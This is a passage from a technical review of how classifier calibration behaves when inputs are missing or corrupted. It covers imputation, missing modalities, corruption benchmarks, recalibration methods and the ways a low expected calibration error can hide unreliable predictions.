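| Mean fill and mask | 0.08 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.06 | 0.000 |
| MICE, 1 fill, using labels | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.056 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| MICE, 100 fills, ignoring labels | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| MICE, 100 fills, using labels | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.041 | 0.10 | 0.000 |

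Miscalibration is roughly the squared gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so a value of 0.004 means that they typically differ by about 6 percentage points. With a value that rounds to 0.000, the typical gap can still be up to about 2 points.

In the MNAR simulation, SAEM's miscalibration was zero to three decimal places, even though its probabilities were off by 0.12 on average and it made 5.3 percentage points more errors than an ideal classifier. Each missingness pattern had its own means and variances, which violates SAEM's assumptions. Muller and colleagues call it the worst method for both classification and probability estimation, although a few versions of MICE score slightly worse in their full results. Mean imputation under MCAR also had no measurable miscalibration, with probabilities off by 0.08. This happens because calibration measures pool people who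 received the same probability, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

In the MICE rows, going from 1 fill to 100 cut the probability error under MCAR from 0.10 to 0.01 when the imputation model used the labels in training. With 100 fills but no labels, the error was still 0.06.

Averages over missingness patterns can also hide poor performance on individual patterns. Under MNAR, mean imputation with a mask did worse than the separate models by 0.02 in classification on average, but Muller and colleagues report a difference of 0.05 on two of the patterns. They warn that such patterns may correspond to particular groups of people. The warning is sensible, but the figures behind it are a little uncertain, because the plot for separate patterns is captioned as showing probability error, and the average difference on that measure is also 0.05.

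The ranking changes completely with only 100 training records under MCAR. The separate models had a miscalibration of 0.120 and a probability error of 0.33, compared with 0.008 and 0.12 for mean fills. Only about 24 of the 100 records are complete, and the rest are spread over 30 other patterns. Muller and colleagues recommend mean fills as a baseline for small samples and separate models for large ones.

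Mean fills did worse when some inputs had skewed or strongly curved relationships with the others. With 50,000 training records, their miscalibration was 0.003 under MCAR and 0.011 under MNAR. The MNAR figure corresponds to a typical gap of about 10 percentage points, and adding a mask reduced it to 0.004. The most accurate method imputed with random forests and also used the labels and the mask. It reduced miscalibration to 0.000, but its probabilities were still off by 0.06. The true probabilities in this MNAR simulation were estimates from a large random forest, so small differences there don't mean much.

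Muller and colleagues found that adding a mask after imputation often made predictions worse on the 20 real datasets, probably because the mask doubles the number of inputs and most of the datasets are small.

### Neural networks that have never seen a mask

The models in that simulation were all logistic regressions. With a deep network trained on complete inputs, a placeholder can also make the input unlike anything in the training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a network that correctly detects a brain tumour in a scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover other parts of the image, even though the tumour is still visible. The paper is mainly about methods that explain a prediction by removing parts of the input and observing how the output changes, but the same thing can happen whenever a placeholder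 replaces missing data.

They tested an image network on three sets of medical images, the language model Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of medical exam questions, and decision trees on three sets of tabular data. For images they blacked out patches, for text they replaced words with a meaningless string, and for tables they filled in the mean. They then compared how often the model predicted each class with and without the masks, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

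missingness bias = Σ qₖ · log(qₖ / pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class k, and qₖ is the same share for masked inputs. If a network predicts "tumour" for 50% of complete scans and 20% of masked ones, the bias is 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) = 0.19.

Despite the word "calibration" in the paper's title, this bias doesn't measure calibration, because it uses neither the true labels nor the confidences. A network that predicts each class as often as before has zero bias, even if it is very overconfident. An ideal classifier can also have a large bias. Suppose that 60% of patients have a tumour and that black patches cover the whole scan. The best prediction is then "tumour" for everyone with a confidence of 0.6, which is calibrated. If the classifier was always right on complete scans, its bias is log(1/0.6) = 0.51.

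The choice of measure also explains why temperature scaling seemed to fail. On one of the image datasets, the bias was 0.170 before temperature scaling and 0.165 after, and on one of the tabular datasets it was 0.102 both times. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, so it can't change how often each class is predicted, and any small difference presumably comes from the random choice of masks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether temperature scaling corrected the confidences. A version of Platt scaling that gives each class its own slope and offset can change predictions, but it slightly increased the bias on both datasets, to 0.202 and 0.108.

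Sridhar and colleagues propose a more flexible correction, which multiplies the vector of logits by a matrix and adds an offset. It reduced the bias to 0.009 on the same image dataset and to 0.00002 on the tabular one, without lowering accuracy. Separate corrections for different amounts of masking worked better than a single one. Fine-tuning the image networks on masked images also reduced the bias, to at most 0.027 on all three datasets.

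A learned correction to the network's probabilities can remove much of the shift in predicted classes that masking causes, without retraining the network. The corrected probabilities may still be miscalibrated, because the correction is trained to reproduce the network's prediction on the complete input, even when that prediction is wrong. Suppose the network is right on 80% of complete scans and the masks cover nothing important. The correction then learns to predict the original class with a confidence near 1, although that class is right only 80% of the time.

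### Networks trained to handle a missing modality

Researchers have rarely measured calibration directly in neural networks with missing inputs, and most who have were proposing a new method. Their measurements tend to concern missing modalities, such as a scan or a caption. Comparable figures for a failed sensor or a missing laboratory value are even harder to find.

*Privileged On-Policy Distillation for Calibrated Alzheimer's Diagnosis With Missing Modalities* (Nguyen, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful attempts to handle missing inputs. Each patient has at least one of a clinical record, biological markers such as proteins in the spinal fluid, and an MRI scan, which gives seven possible combinations. Patients with similar clinical records can have very different scans, so a classifier trained on a single estimate of the missing scan doesn't learn how much the scan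 could vary.

The GRIP network works on compressed summaries of each modality. For a missing modality, it predicts a normal distribution of plausible summaries and draws from it. The classifier also receives as input which summaries are drawn and how uncertain they are. During training, a second model, given the diagnosis, checks whether the distribution is plausible, much as multiple imputation uses the label. The network also learns to give similar predictions for different draws, so in practice it should need only one draw per patient, where an ordinary classifier would need to average over many. In the two-measurement example, a classifier that has an input marking X₂ as a random fill could learn to ignore X₂ and shrink the logit from X₁ instead.

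Nguyen and colleagues tested GRIP on two groups of patients from outside the original study. After they recalibrated every method, GRIP's calibration error was about as low as that of the best other method in each group. In one group, from an Australian study of ageing, its error was about half that of every other deep-learning method or less. These results are encouraging, but a low average error could still hide poor calibration for a particular combination of tests.

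Li, Chen and Han (2025), in *SimMLM*, take a simpler approach. A separate network processes each modality, and a gating network decides how much weight each one gets, with a weight of zero for anything missing. During training they remove modalities at random and add a penalty whenever the loss on an example is higher with more modalities than with fewer:

penalty = λ · max(0, loss with more modalities − loss with fewer)

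This penalty resembles the rule by Ma and colleagues, but it compares losses instead of confidences. Li and colleagues report that it reduced calibration error. That result isn't guaranteed in theory, because the penalty has the same weakness as the earlier rule. More information lowers an ideal classifier's log loss on average, but not on every example. In the example with two medical tests, each test is wrong for 10% of patients. When the second test is wrong, the ideal classifier has a higher loss with both tests than with the first alone, so it is penalized even though it reports the true probabilities. The distortion is probably minor with the small weight that Li and colleagues use (λ = 0.1).

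A network that accepts any combination of M modalities is in effect 2^M − 1 different classifiers. *Robust Multimodal Learning via Entropy-Gated Contrastive Fusion* (2025) points out that standard temperature scaling calibrates only the one that receives all M modalities. Fitting one temperature to a mixture of complete and incomplete inputs doesn't solve this. In the two-measurement example, the correct temperature is 1 for complete records and 1.60 for those without X₂. If the fitted temperature is 1.3, a logit of 2 becomes a confidence of 0.82 for both groups, but the true frequency is 0.88 for complete records and 0.78 for those without X₂.

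The obvious fix is to fit a separate temperature for each common pattern of missing inputs. If too few labelled records have a given pattern, a developer can remove the same inputs from complete records and fit the temperature to those. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) does the equivalent for regression, where the aim is an interval that contains the true value 95% of the time. It sets the width of the intervals using calibration examples with the same modality removed, which makes them wider. It also warns that a change in the missingness mechanism requires new calibration data.

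That warning applies to artificial gaps, because removing an input at random doesn't show how well calibrated the classifier is for patients whose doctors had a reason not to measure it. In the earlier hospital example, 60% of the patients who really lack a reading have the outcome, compared with 20% of the measured patients whose readings are deleted for the test.

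## What happens to calibration when inputs are corrupted?

Corruption usually makes a classifier less accurate. Its effect on calibration depends on whether confidence falls less than accuracy, as much, or more.

### Noise and fading have opposite effects

All three can happen to a single classifier. Suppose it sorts objects into two equally common classes by a brightness reading, x. Readings in each class are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and their mean is +1 in the positive class and −1 in the other. The best possible classifier outputs a logit of 2x. It is right 84.1% of the time and perfectly calibrated.

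Now let a corruption change the two averages to ±c and the variance to v. The logarithm of the ratio between the two normal densities gives the new correct logit:

((x + c)² − (x − c)²) / 2v = 2cx/v

The classifier still reports 2x, so the temperature that would repair it is T = v/c.

| Corruption | Averages | Variance | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±1 | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 1 |
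| Noise | ±1 | 2 | 76.0% | 85.9% | 2 |
| Strong noise | ±1 | 4 | 69.1% | 88.5% | 4 |
| Fading | ±0.5 | 0.25 | 84.1% | 73.5% | 0.5 |
| Fading and weak noise | ±0.5 | 0.5 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 1 |

Noise makes the classifier less accurate but more confident, because it scatters readings further from zero and the formula assigns high confidence to readings far from zero. Fading pulls every reading towards zero, which lowers confidence even though the classes are as easy to separate as before. In the last row, the two effects cancel and the classifier stays calibrated.

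An image network has far more inputs and no such simple formula, so we have to measure how it responds to corruption. Corruption mostly pushes these networks towards overconfidence. Hekler and colleagues tested six of them and found that corrupted and otherwise unfamiliar images generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six, though the size of the effect varied a lot between networks.

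### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They contain degraded copies of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. A program applies one type of corruption to each image and keeps the original label. The types include fog, snow, frost, motion blur, defocus blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each comes in five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). Many studies use 15 types, which makes 75 degraded test sets. Hekler and colleagues used 19 for ImageNet-C, which makes 95.

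Every version contains the same photographs, so a drop in accuracy must come from the corruption. The overlap also means that anyone who fits a temperature on some of the clean images must leave the corrupted copies of those images out of the test. Hekler and colleagues set aside 10% of the ImageNet test photographs for fitting the temperature, and Minderer and colleagues set aside 20%.

The benchmarks cover a narrow kind of change. They include no new kinds of object, leave the frequency of each class unchanged, and apply one corruption at a time, whereas a real photograph can be dark, blurred and heavily compressed at once. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) note in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* that CIFAR-10-C keeps the task and the set of classes fixed, and they don't extend their results to distribution shift in general.

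The program also degrades every image regardless of its content, much as values missing completely at random are missing regardless of the data. In a hospital, blurred scans may be more common among patients who are in too much pain to lie still, in which case the blur is evidence about the diagnosis. Neither benchmark can test how a classifier handles corruption that is related to the label.

Averages over corruption types can also mislead. Severity is defined separately for each corruption, so severity 3 of fog and severity 3 of pixelation may remove different amounts of information. Overconfidence on one type can cancel underconfidence on another, as happens inside a wide bin. Pooling equal numbers of the noisy and faded readings from the example gives a mean confidence of 79.7% and an accuracy of 80.1%.

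ECE is also hard to compare across severities because its upward bias tends to be smaller for more accurate networks, as Minderer and colleagues show. They used 40,000 photographs in 100 bins of 400. By the formula for the expected gap, a perfectly calibrated network would have an ECE of about 0.012 if its confidences were all near 0.9, and about 0.020 if they were all near 0.5. Part of any small rise in ECE with severity may therefore be sampling error. With the 15 bins that Hekler and colleagues used, the same drop in confidence would raise ECE only from about 0.004 to 0.007.

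### What earlier networks did

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty when the test data differ from the training data. Accuracy and calibration got worse as the data moved further from the training set. Recalibrating a trained network on clean data wasn't enough to keep it calibrated on shifted data, and a method that improved calibration on clean data didn't necessarily improve it on shifted data.

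Ovadia and colleagues report that the methods that did surprisingly well marginalise over models, meaning that they average the predictions of several models. One simple way is to train the same network several times from different random starting points. Suppose three such networks each give a clean photograph of a cat a 0.9 probability of being a cat, so their average is also 0.9. On a blurred copy, two still give 0.9 but the third gives 0.1, and the average drops to 0.63. Disagreement lowers the confidence even when each network alone is very confident. If all three make the same mistake, averaging doesn't help.

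These results are for networks from 2019. Two years later, Minderer and colleagues tested their 180 image networks, from 16 families, on 79 datasets. Calibration still generally got worse as the corruptions in ImageNet-C became more severe, but much more slowly in two of the newer families, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. ViT treats an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer also works on patches but uses simpler layers. Neither relies on convolution, the standard technique of sliding small filters across an image. Calibration in these two families worsened so slowly that Minderer and colleagues thought the loss of accuracy would matter more in practice.

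Within most model families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones, especially after temperature scaling.

The ranking of networks on clean images also carried over to other data better than the earlier results had suggested. If no other network beat a given one on both accuracy and calibration on clean images, none did on several sets of naturally different images either. This doesn't contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who compared ways of improving a network's uncertainty estimates rather than families of network.

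Minderer and colleagues attribute much of the difference between families to architecture because they ruled out network size and the amount of training data. Changing a network's size improved accuracy but worsened calibration, or the reverse, and didn't close the gap to a better family. The amount of training data had no consistent effect. For one convolutional network, pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images gave calibration errors on clean photographs of 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% after temperature scaling. However, this is an argument by elimination, and the families also differ in how researchers trained them, which could explain some of the difference.

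They also asked whether to prefer an accurate network or a well-calibrated one. Of two networks from the same family, one had an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. They assumed a person could take over low-confidence cases at a fixed cost. The more accurate network had the lower total cost unless people took over more than 70% of the cases.

### Newer networks start out underconfident

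Hekler and colleagues compared three older designs (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) with three that they call current-generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). All three newer networks were underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs. ViT was 81.8% accurate, which was lower than ConvNeXt, but its ECE of 3.8% was less than half of ConvNeXt's.

On ImageNet-C, the older networks' calibration error rose steadily with severity, while the newer networks' calibration error fell. The newer networks had initially been underconfident, so their accuracy moved closer to their confidence as it dropped. This lower calibration error doesn't make their predictions more useful. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on severely corrupted images, while some of the other newer networks became slightly overconfident.

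Results were similar for natural changes in the images. ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 new photographs that researchers collected by following the original ImageNet procedure. The newer networks' ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower on these photographs than on the original ones, and the older networks' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

ImageNet-A is much harder. Researchers selected its 7,500 photographs because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The older networks' calibration got much worse, while the newer networks' calibration barely changed. But the comparison is biased against ResNet, because Hekler and colleagues tested a ResNet-50, the same design used to select the photographs.

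The newer networks' advantage didn't hold on medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. They then degraded the test photographs with 15 corruptions, some of them specific to medicine, such as black corners or printed characters. This time calibration error rose along with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error of the four networks tested.

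The same designs behaved differently after different training, which is evidence against a purely architectural explanation. Hekler and colleagues suggest that pretraining on very large numbers of similar images improves calibration on degraded photographs of everyday objects. They didn't vary the design, the pretraining data and the training method separately, so the cause remains uncertain. The three newer designs date from 2022 and 2023, and later networks may behave differently.

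Whether calibration error rises or falls on ImageNet-C is therefore a poor guide to how it will change in a hospital or factory. A developer needs to degrade images from the actual application and measure confidence and accuracy at each level of severity.

### One temperature, two severities

A fitted temperature can fail on corrupted images even if it works perfectly on clean ones. To see why, let the brightness classifier be underconfident at first, reporting a logit of x instead of 2x. The best temperature on clean readings is T = 0.5, which doubles the logit. Here is what happens when we keep that temperature and add noise at two severities:

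| Readings | Accuracy | Confidence, no recalibration | Confidence, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.1% | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Noise | 76.0% | 76.0% | 85.9% |
| Strong noise | 69.1% | 79.6% | 88.5% |

At the lower severity, the original classifier happens to be perfectly calibrated, and applying the temperature makes it almost 10 points overconfident. At the higher severity, the original is already 10 points overconfident, and applying the temperature increases this to 19. The correct temperatures for the three rows are 0.5, 1 and 2, so no single temperature calibrates all three.

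EVA follows this pattern on ImageNet-C. At severities 1 and 2, recalibration on clean photographs improved the newer networks' calibration. At severities 4 and 5, temperature scaling harmed EVA's calibration, and so did the three other recalibration methods that Hekler and colleagues tried. Recalibration did harm even under the mild change to ImageNet-V2.

Temperature scaling still helped ConvNeXt a great deal on ImageNet-V2, probably because the network remained underconfident and scaling raised its confidence. On ImageNet-A, scaling raised confidence too much, and the recalibrated network had a higher ECE than the original. ResNet and ViT, which needed their confidence lowered, benefited on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A.

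More flexible recalibration methods didn't solve the problem. Isotonic regression and spline fitting beat temperature scaling on clean images, but their lead shrank as severity rose, and for ViT at severity 5, temperature scaling beat both. Their extra flexibility lets them fit the clean data more closely, which helps little when corruption has changed the relationship between confidence and accuracy.

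A developer can fit a separate temperature for each severity of an expected corruption, just as for each missingness pattern. But the deployed system then has to recognise how badly each image is degraded, and a new type of corruption may need a temperature that nobody has fitted.

### Training without images from the new setting

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce FGR in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*. This training method needs no images from the setting where the network will be used. They reason that networks often rely on fine textures, which noise and blur easily disrupt, instead of more stable shapes, so FGR removes fine detail from a random share of the training images.

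It does this with a filter that cuts each image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and expresses each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The filter then rounds the strength of each pattern, which removes much of the fine detail, and rebuilds the image.

Filtering has a side effect, because a network trained on many coarse images becomes underconfident on sharp ones. FGR counters this during training, which changes the network's weights in small steps. It computes the gradient of the main training loss, g_main, and the gradient of a smooth version of ECE on unfiltered images, g_cal. Each gradient is the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and a training step goes the opposite way. If the two gradients point in conflicting directions, so that g_main · g_cal is negative, FGR replaces the main gradient with

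g = g_main − (g_main · g_cal / ‖g_cal‖²) · g_cal

This removes the part of the step that would raise the calibration error. For example, if g_main = (2, −1) and g_cal = (0, 1), the result is (2, 0). For a small enough step, the calibration error on clean training images is guaranteed not to rise, apart from a negligible term, but this guarantee doesn't extend to corrupted images.

Both filtering and the gradient correction are necessary. In one experiment on clean CIFAR-10 images, filtering alone gave an ECE of 11.5%, compared with 0.65% for the full method. The gradient correction alone kept the clean error low, at 2.2%, but left an ECE of 18.6% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 6.8% for the full method.

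The main results below are ECE values for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. The first three test sets contain synthetic corruptions. Camelyon17 has a natural shift, since its test images show tissue from hospitals that didn't supply the training data. Dual focal loss is the training loss that FGR builds on.

| Test set | Ordinary training | Ordinary training and temperature scaling | Dual focal loss | FGR |
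|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 23.5% | 17.2% | 16.2% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 41.2% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 8.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 25.8% | 36.2% | 13.1% | 12.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 12.2% | 6.2% | 2.7% | 2.4% |

FGR is far better calibrated than an ordinary network in every row, but much of the improvement comes from the loss function. FGR is much better calibrated than dual focal loss alone only on CIFAR-10-C. On Camelyon17 it leads by 0.4 points, but Zhang and colleagues measured its error there as 1.1% instead of 2.4% in a separate experiment, so a difference this small may not be meaningful.

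Temperature scaling increased the ordinary network's calibration error on Tiny-ImageNet-C by 10 points. Most likely, the best temperature on clean images was below 1, as in the brightness example, so scaling raised confidence that was already too high on the corrupted images.

The synthetic results may also slightly overstate how well the method works. The filter uses the rounding tables of the JPEG format, and JPEG compression is one of the corruptions in the benchmark. FGR therefore trains on something very close to one of its test conditions, although it never trains on benchmark images.

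A method that does well on synthetic corruptions may not do well on natural ones. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, reached 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 75.1% for FGR, and its ECE was only 2 points higher than FGR's. On Camelyon17, where the shift is natural, its ECE was 17.0%, worse than that of ordinary training.

Results also depend on the starting network. When Zhang and colleagues used a small pretrained ViT instead of a DenseNet trained from scratch, ordinary training gave an ECE of 5.5% on CIFAR-10-C. FGR reduced this to 2.8%, about the same as dual focal loss alone. On Camelyon17, FGR lowered the ViT's ECE from 16.3% to 10.1%, but accuracy fell from 82.4% to 76.0%. FGR adds about 18% to training time, though a version that fine-tunes an existing network takes less compute.

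### Using unlabelled images from the new setting

A developer can use unlabeled images from the new setting to adjust the network's confidence. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, first ask when a network stays calibrated after its inputs change. They assume covariate shift, meaning that some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the probability of each class for any given input stays the same.

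Under that assumption, accuracy at a given confidence s stays the same exactly when

E_old[P(correct | X) | confidence = s] = E_new[P(correct | X) | confidence = s]

For a classifier to stay calibrated in a new setting, the inputs that receive each confidence s must be as easy on average as they were in the original setting. The hospital classifier fails this condition at the clinic because more of its predictions with confidence 0.80 are for incomplete records, which are harder. A network stays calibrated on quite different photographs if the mix of easy and hard ones at each confidence is unchanged.

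The method adds a penalty to training that measures how far the network is from meeting this condition. A second output of the network learns, from labelled images in the old setting, to estimate the chance that each prediction is right. The program groups images by confidence and compares the average estimate in the two settings:

penalty = Σ (share of new images in the bin) · |average estimate, old − average estimate, new|

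If the bin near a confidence of 0.9 holds half of the drawings, and its estimates average 0.88 for photographs and 0.60 for drawings, it adds half of the difference, or 0.14, to the penalty. Computing the penalty doesn't require labels for the drawings. But the second output is trained only on photographs, so its estimates for drawings could also be wrong.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on natural shifts where training and test images differ greatly. They used ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the ImageNet classes, to test networks trained only on labelled photographs. They used SVHN, which contains street-level photographs of house numbers, to test networks trained on labelled handwritten digits. The last column shows the ECE after calibration with labels from the new setting.

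| New images | Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Expectation consistency | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | ResNet152 | 64.3% | 62.8% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | DenseNet161 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 11.7% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | ViT-L | 55.8% | 53.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 61.9% | 61.3% | 21.5% | 1.0% |
| SVHN | ResNet20 | 68.2% | 68.1% | 36.8% | 0.5% |
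| SVHN | DenseNet40 | 80.8% | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.9% |

Temperature scaling on the old data hardly helped. Expectation consistency loss removed more than three quarters of the error on the drawings, but predictions on the house numbers remained very badly calibrated. PseudoCal, an earlier method that creates artificial labelled examples by blending unlabelled images, did nearly as well on the drawings, with errors between 13% and 17%. It did much worse on the house numbers.

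The correction changed accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points, so it didn't make the networks much better at recognising drawings. If DenseNet161 was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 69.1% means it classified at most 30.9% of the drawings correctly. The correction mostly brings its confidence closer to its low accuracy, which is still useful if the system passes doubtful cases to a person.

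These results don't show how well the method would work on blur or noise, because none of its real datasets is a corruption benchmark. The covariate shift assumption may also fail under such corruption. In the brightness example, a reading of 1 means an 88% chance of the positive class when readings are clean but a 73% chance when they are noisy, so the probability for the same input changes. The assumption is more plausible for image networks, because noise is often visible in the image, which makes a noisy photograph a different input from a clean one. Nakai and colleagues call CIFAR-10-C "controlled covariate shift", but say they didn't test whether the class probabilities stay the same.

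FGR can prepare a network for unanticipated corruptions, and most of the evidence for it comes from synthetic ones. Expectation consistency loss needs unlabelled images from the new setting, and the evidence for it comes from natural shifts. If some of those images can be labelled, the last column of the table suggests that labels help far more than either method, although an error near 1% is probably optimistic for a small labelled sample.

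## When is calibration error low although the predictions are unreliable?

A low ECE means that confidence and accuracy agree on average in each bin. Opposite errors can cancel inside a wide bin. Even with narrower bins and more data, the ECE can be near zero while the predictions are wrong for one kind of input, useless for telling cases apart, or less accurate than they used to be.

### Opposite errors on complete and incomplete inputs

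The earlier table of 1,000 predictions had an ECE of 0.04. Half of those predictions are for incomplete inputs, and each bin holds equal numbers of complete and incomplete ones. Separating them gives:

| Confidence | Predictions of each kind | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, incomplete | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 250 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
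| ECE | | 0.053 | 0.133 | 0.040 |

In all three bins, the classifier is underconfident on complete inputs and overconfident on incomplete ones. These errors cancel when the two groups are pooled, so the overall ECE is lower than the ECE of either group. In the top bin, 18% of the predictions for incomplete inputs are wrong, though their confidence implies an error rate of 5%.

With the same bins throughout, the pooled ECE can't exceed the weighted average of the groups' ECEs, here 0.093, for the same reason that merging bins can't raise the ECE. It can be as low as zero. If a developer recalibrates this classifier on the pooled data, changing its confidences from 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95 to 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, the pooled ECE falls to 0, but the ECE of each group is now 0.093. Recalibration has improved calibration on the incomplete inputs and worsened it on the complete ones, yet a reliability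 diagram of all the predictions would show every point on the diagonal.

### Calibration within every group

The obvious remedy is to require calibration within each group, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) call multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned about discrimination. For example, a bank could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average. Those predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they hurt the members who are likely to repay.

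Take a collection of groups, each containing at least a share γ of the population. A classifier is α-multicalibrated if, for every group S in the collection and every reported value v,

|v − P(Y = positive | f(X) = v, X in S)| ≤ α

The formal definition makes an exception for a small fraction of each group, because some values are too rare to check. The groups can overlap, and each can be any set of inputs that a chosen type of computation, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree, can identify. For example, "blood test missing" and "blood test missing and aged over 70" can both be groups.

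The algorithm starts with any classifier and looks for a group and a reported value where the gap is larger than α. It moves those predictions towards the group's observed frequency and searches again. If the event is "the prediction is right", one step would change the reported value from 0.80 to 0.64 for the 150 incomplete inputs in the table above. This would reduce their average squared distance from the true probabilities by 0.16², or 0.026. That distance can't go below zero, so the algorithm stops after a limited number of corrections.

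Multicalibration doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor exists whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities is less than 6α above that of the best predictor in any chosen set. This guarantee is weak unless α is small. With α = 0.05, the margin is 0.3, which even a predictor that always answers 0.5 would satisfy, since its mean squared distance is at most 0.25. Their proof is more reassuring than the bound because it shows that large corrections to the predictions also make them more accurate.

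The real limit is data. The number of labelled examples that their algorithm needs is at most proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it depends strongly on the size of the smallest one. Reducing γ from 10% to 1% makes the bound 32 times as large. If the 1,024 missingness patterns of ten features were all equally common, each would hold less than 0.1% of the records.

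Checking calibration within each pattern is hard for the same reason. At a confidence of 0.80, a bin needs 24 predictions before a gap of 16 points reaches the edge of the 95% consistency bar. Three bins for each of 1,024 patterns would require more than 70,000 labelled records, spread evenly across the bins. A workable compromise is to check the few most common patterns and ten large, overlapping groups, one for each missing feature. This can still miss an error that occurs only when two particular features are both missing.

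### Calibrated but uninformative predictions

With the right temperature for moderately noisy readings, the classifier in the earlier brightness example is calibrated and correct 76.0% of the time. A second classifier that recognises noisy readings and gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every one would be correct half the time, so its calibration error would also be zero.

If the noise had destroyed all the information in a reading, 0.5 would be the right answer. It is a failure here only because a better answer was available, but ECE is low in both cases. ECE is also low for any classifier that predicts the class frequencies for corrupted inputs, whether or not a better answer was available, as long as those frequencies are correct for the corrupted inputs.

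A classifier can also keep its accuracy while its confidence becomes useless. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* demonstrates this with a deliberately trivial method, mean replacement. It measures a network's accuracy on held-out data and then reports that number as the confidence of every prediction, without changing the predicted classes. Chidambaram and Ge applied it to a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, with 10,000 photographs for recalibration and 40,000 for testing:

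| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 9.4% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Mean replacement | 85.1% | 0.2% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement has by far the lowest ECE, but it gives every photograph a confidence of about 85%. Someone who rereads all predictions below a confidence threshold would therefore reread everything if the threshold were 90% and nothing if it were 80%. A better estimator of calibration error wouldn't reveal this problem, since equal-count bins and SmoothECE also put the error at 0.2%.

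Log loss and the Brier score both get worse, so either can be used to detect the trick. The size of the increase in log loss is a little misleading, though, because some of it comes from how the remaining probability was divided and not from the constant confidence. Mean replacement sets only the confidence, so Chidambaram and Ge divided the remaining 15% evenly among the other 999 classes. The true class of a misclassified photograph then gets a probability of about 0.00015, and these photographs account for about 1.31 of the total log loss of 1.45.

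Nobody is likely to deploy mean replacement, but a milder method could also lower ECE by making confidences more alike. Chidambaram and Ge point out that several influential papers report only accuracy and variants of calibration error, at least in their main text, though they don't dispute those papers' findings. Readers can't detect the problem from these metrics alone. A histogram of the confidences is a quick check, because it will have a single spike if a method has pushed them all together.

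### Accuracy that falls to meet confidence

Suppose a classifier always reports a confidence of 0.80 and is right 90% of the time on clean inputs. As noise increases, its confidence stays the same:

| Inputs | Confidence | Accuracy | Errors in 1,000 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Noisy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 200 | 0 |
| Very noisy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 300 | 0.10 |

ECE is lowest in the middle row, although the classifier makes twice as many errors there as on clean inputs. The first and last rows have the same ECE, but the classifier is underconfident in the first and overconfident in the last, where it makes three times as many errors.

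The result in the middle row is real, because a confidence of 0.80 is closer to the classifier's accuracy on noisy inputs than to its accuracy on clean ones. But the classifier's confidence didn't change at all when noise was added, so the result doesn't show that it handles noise well.

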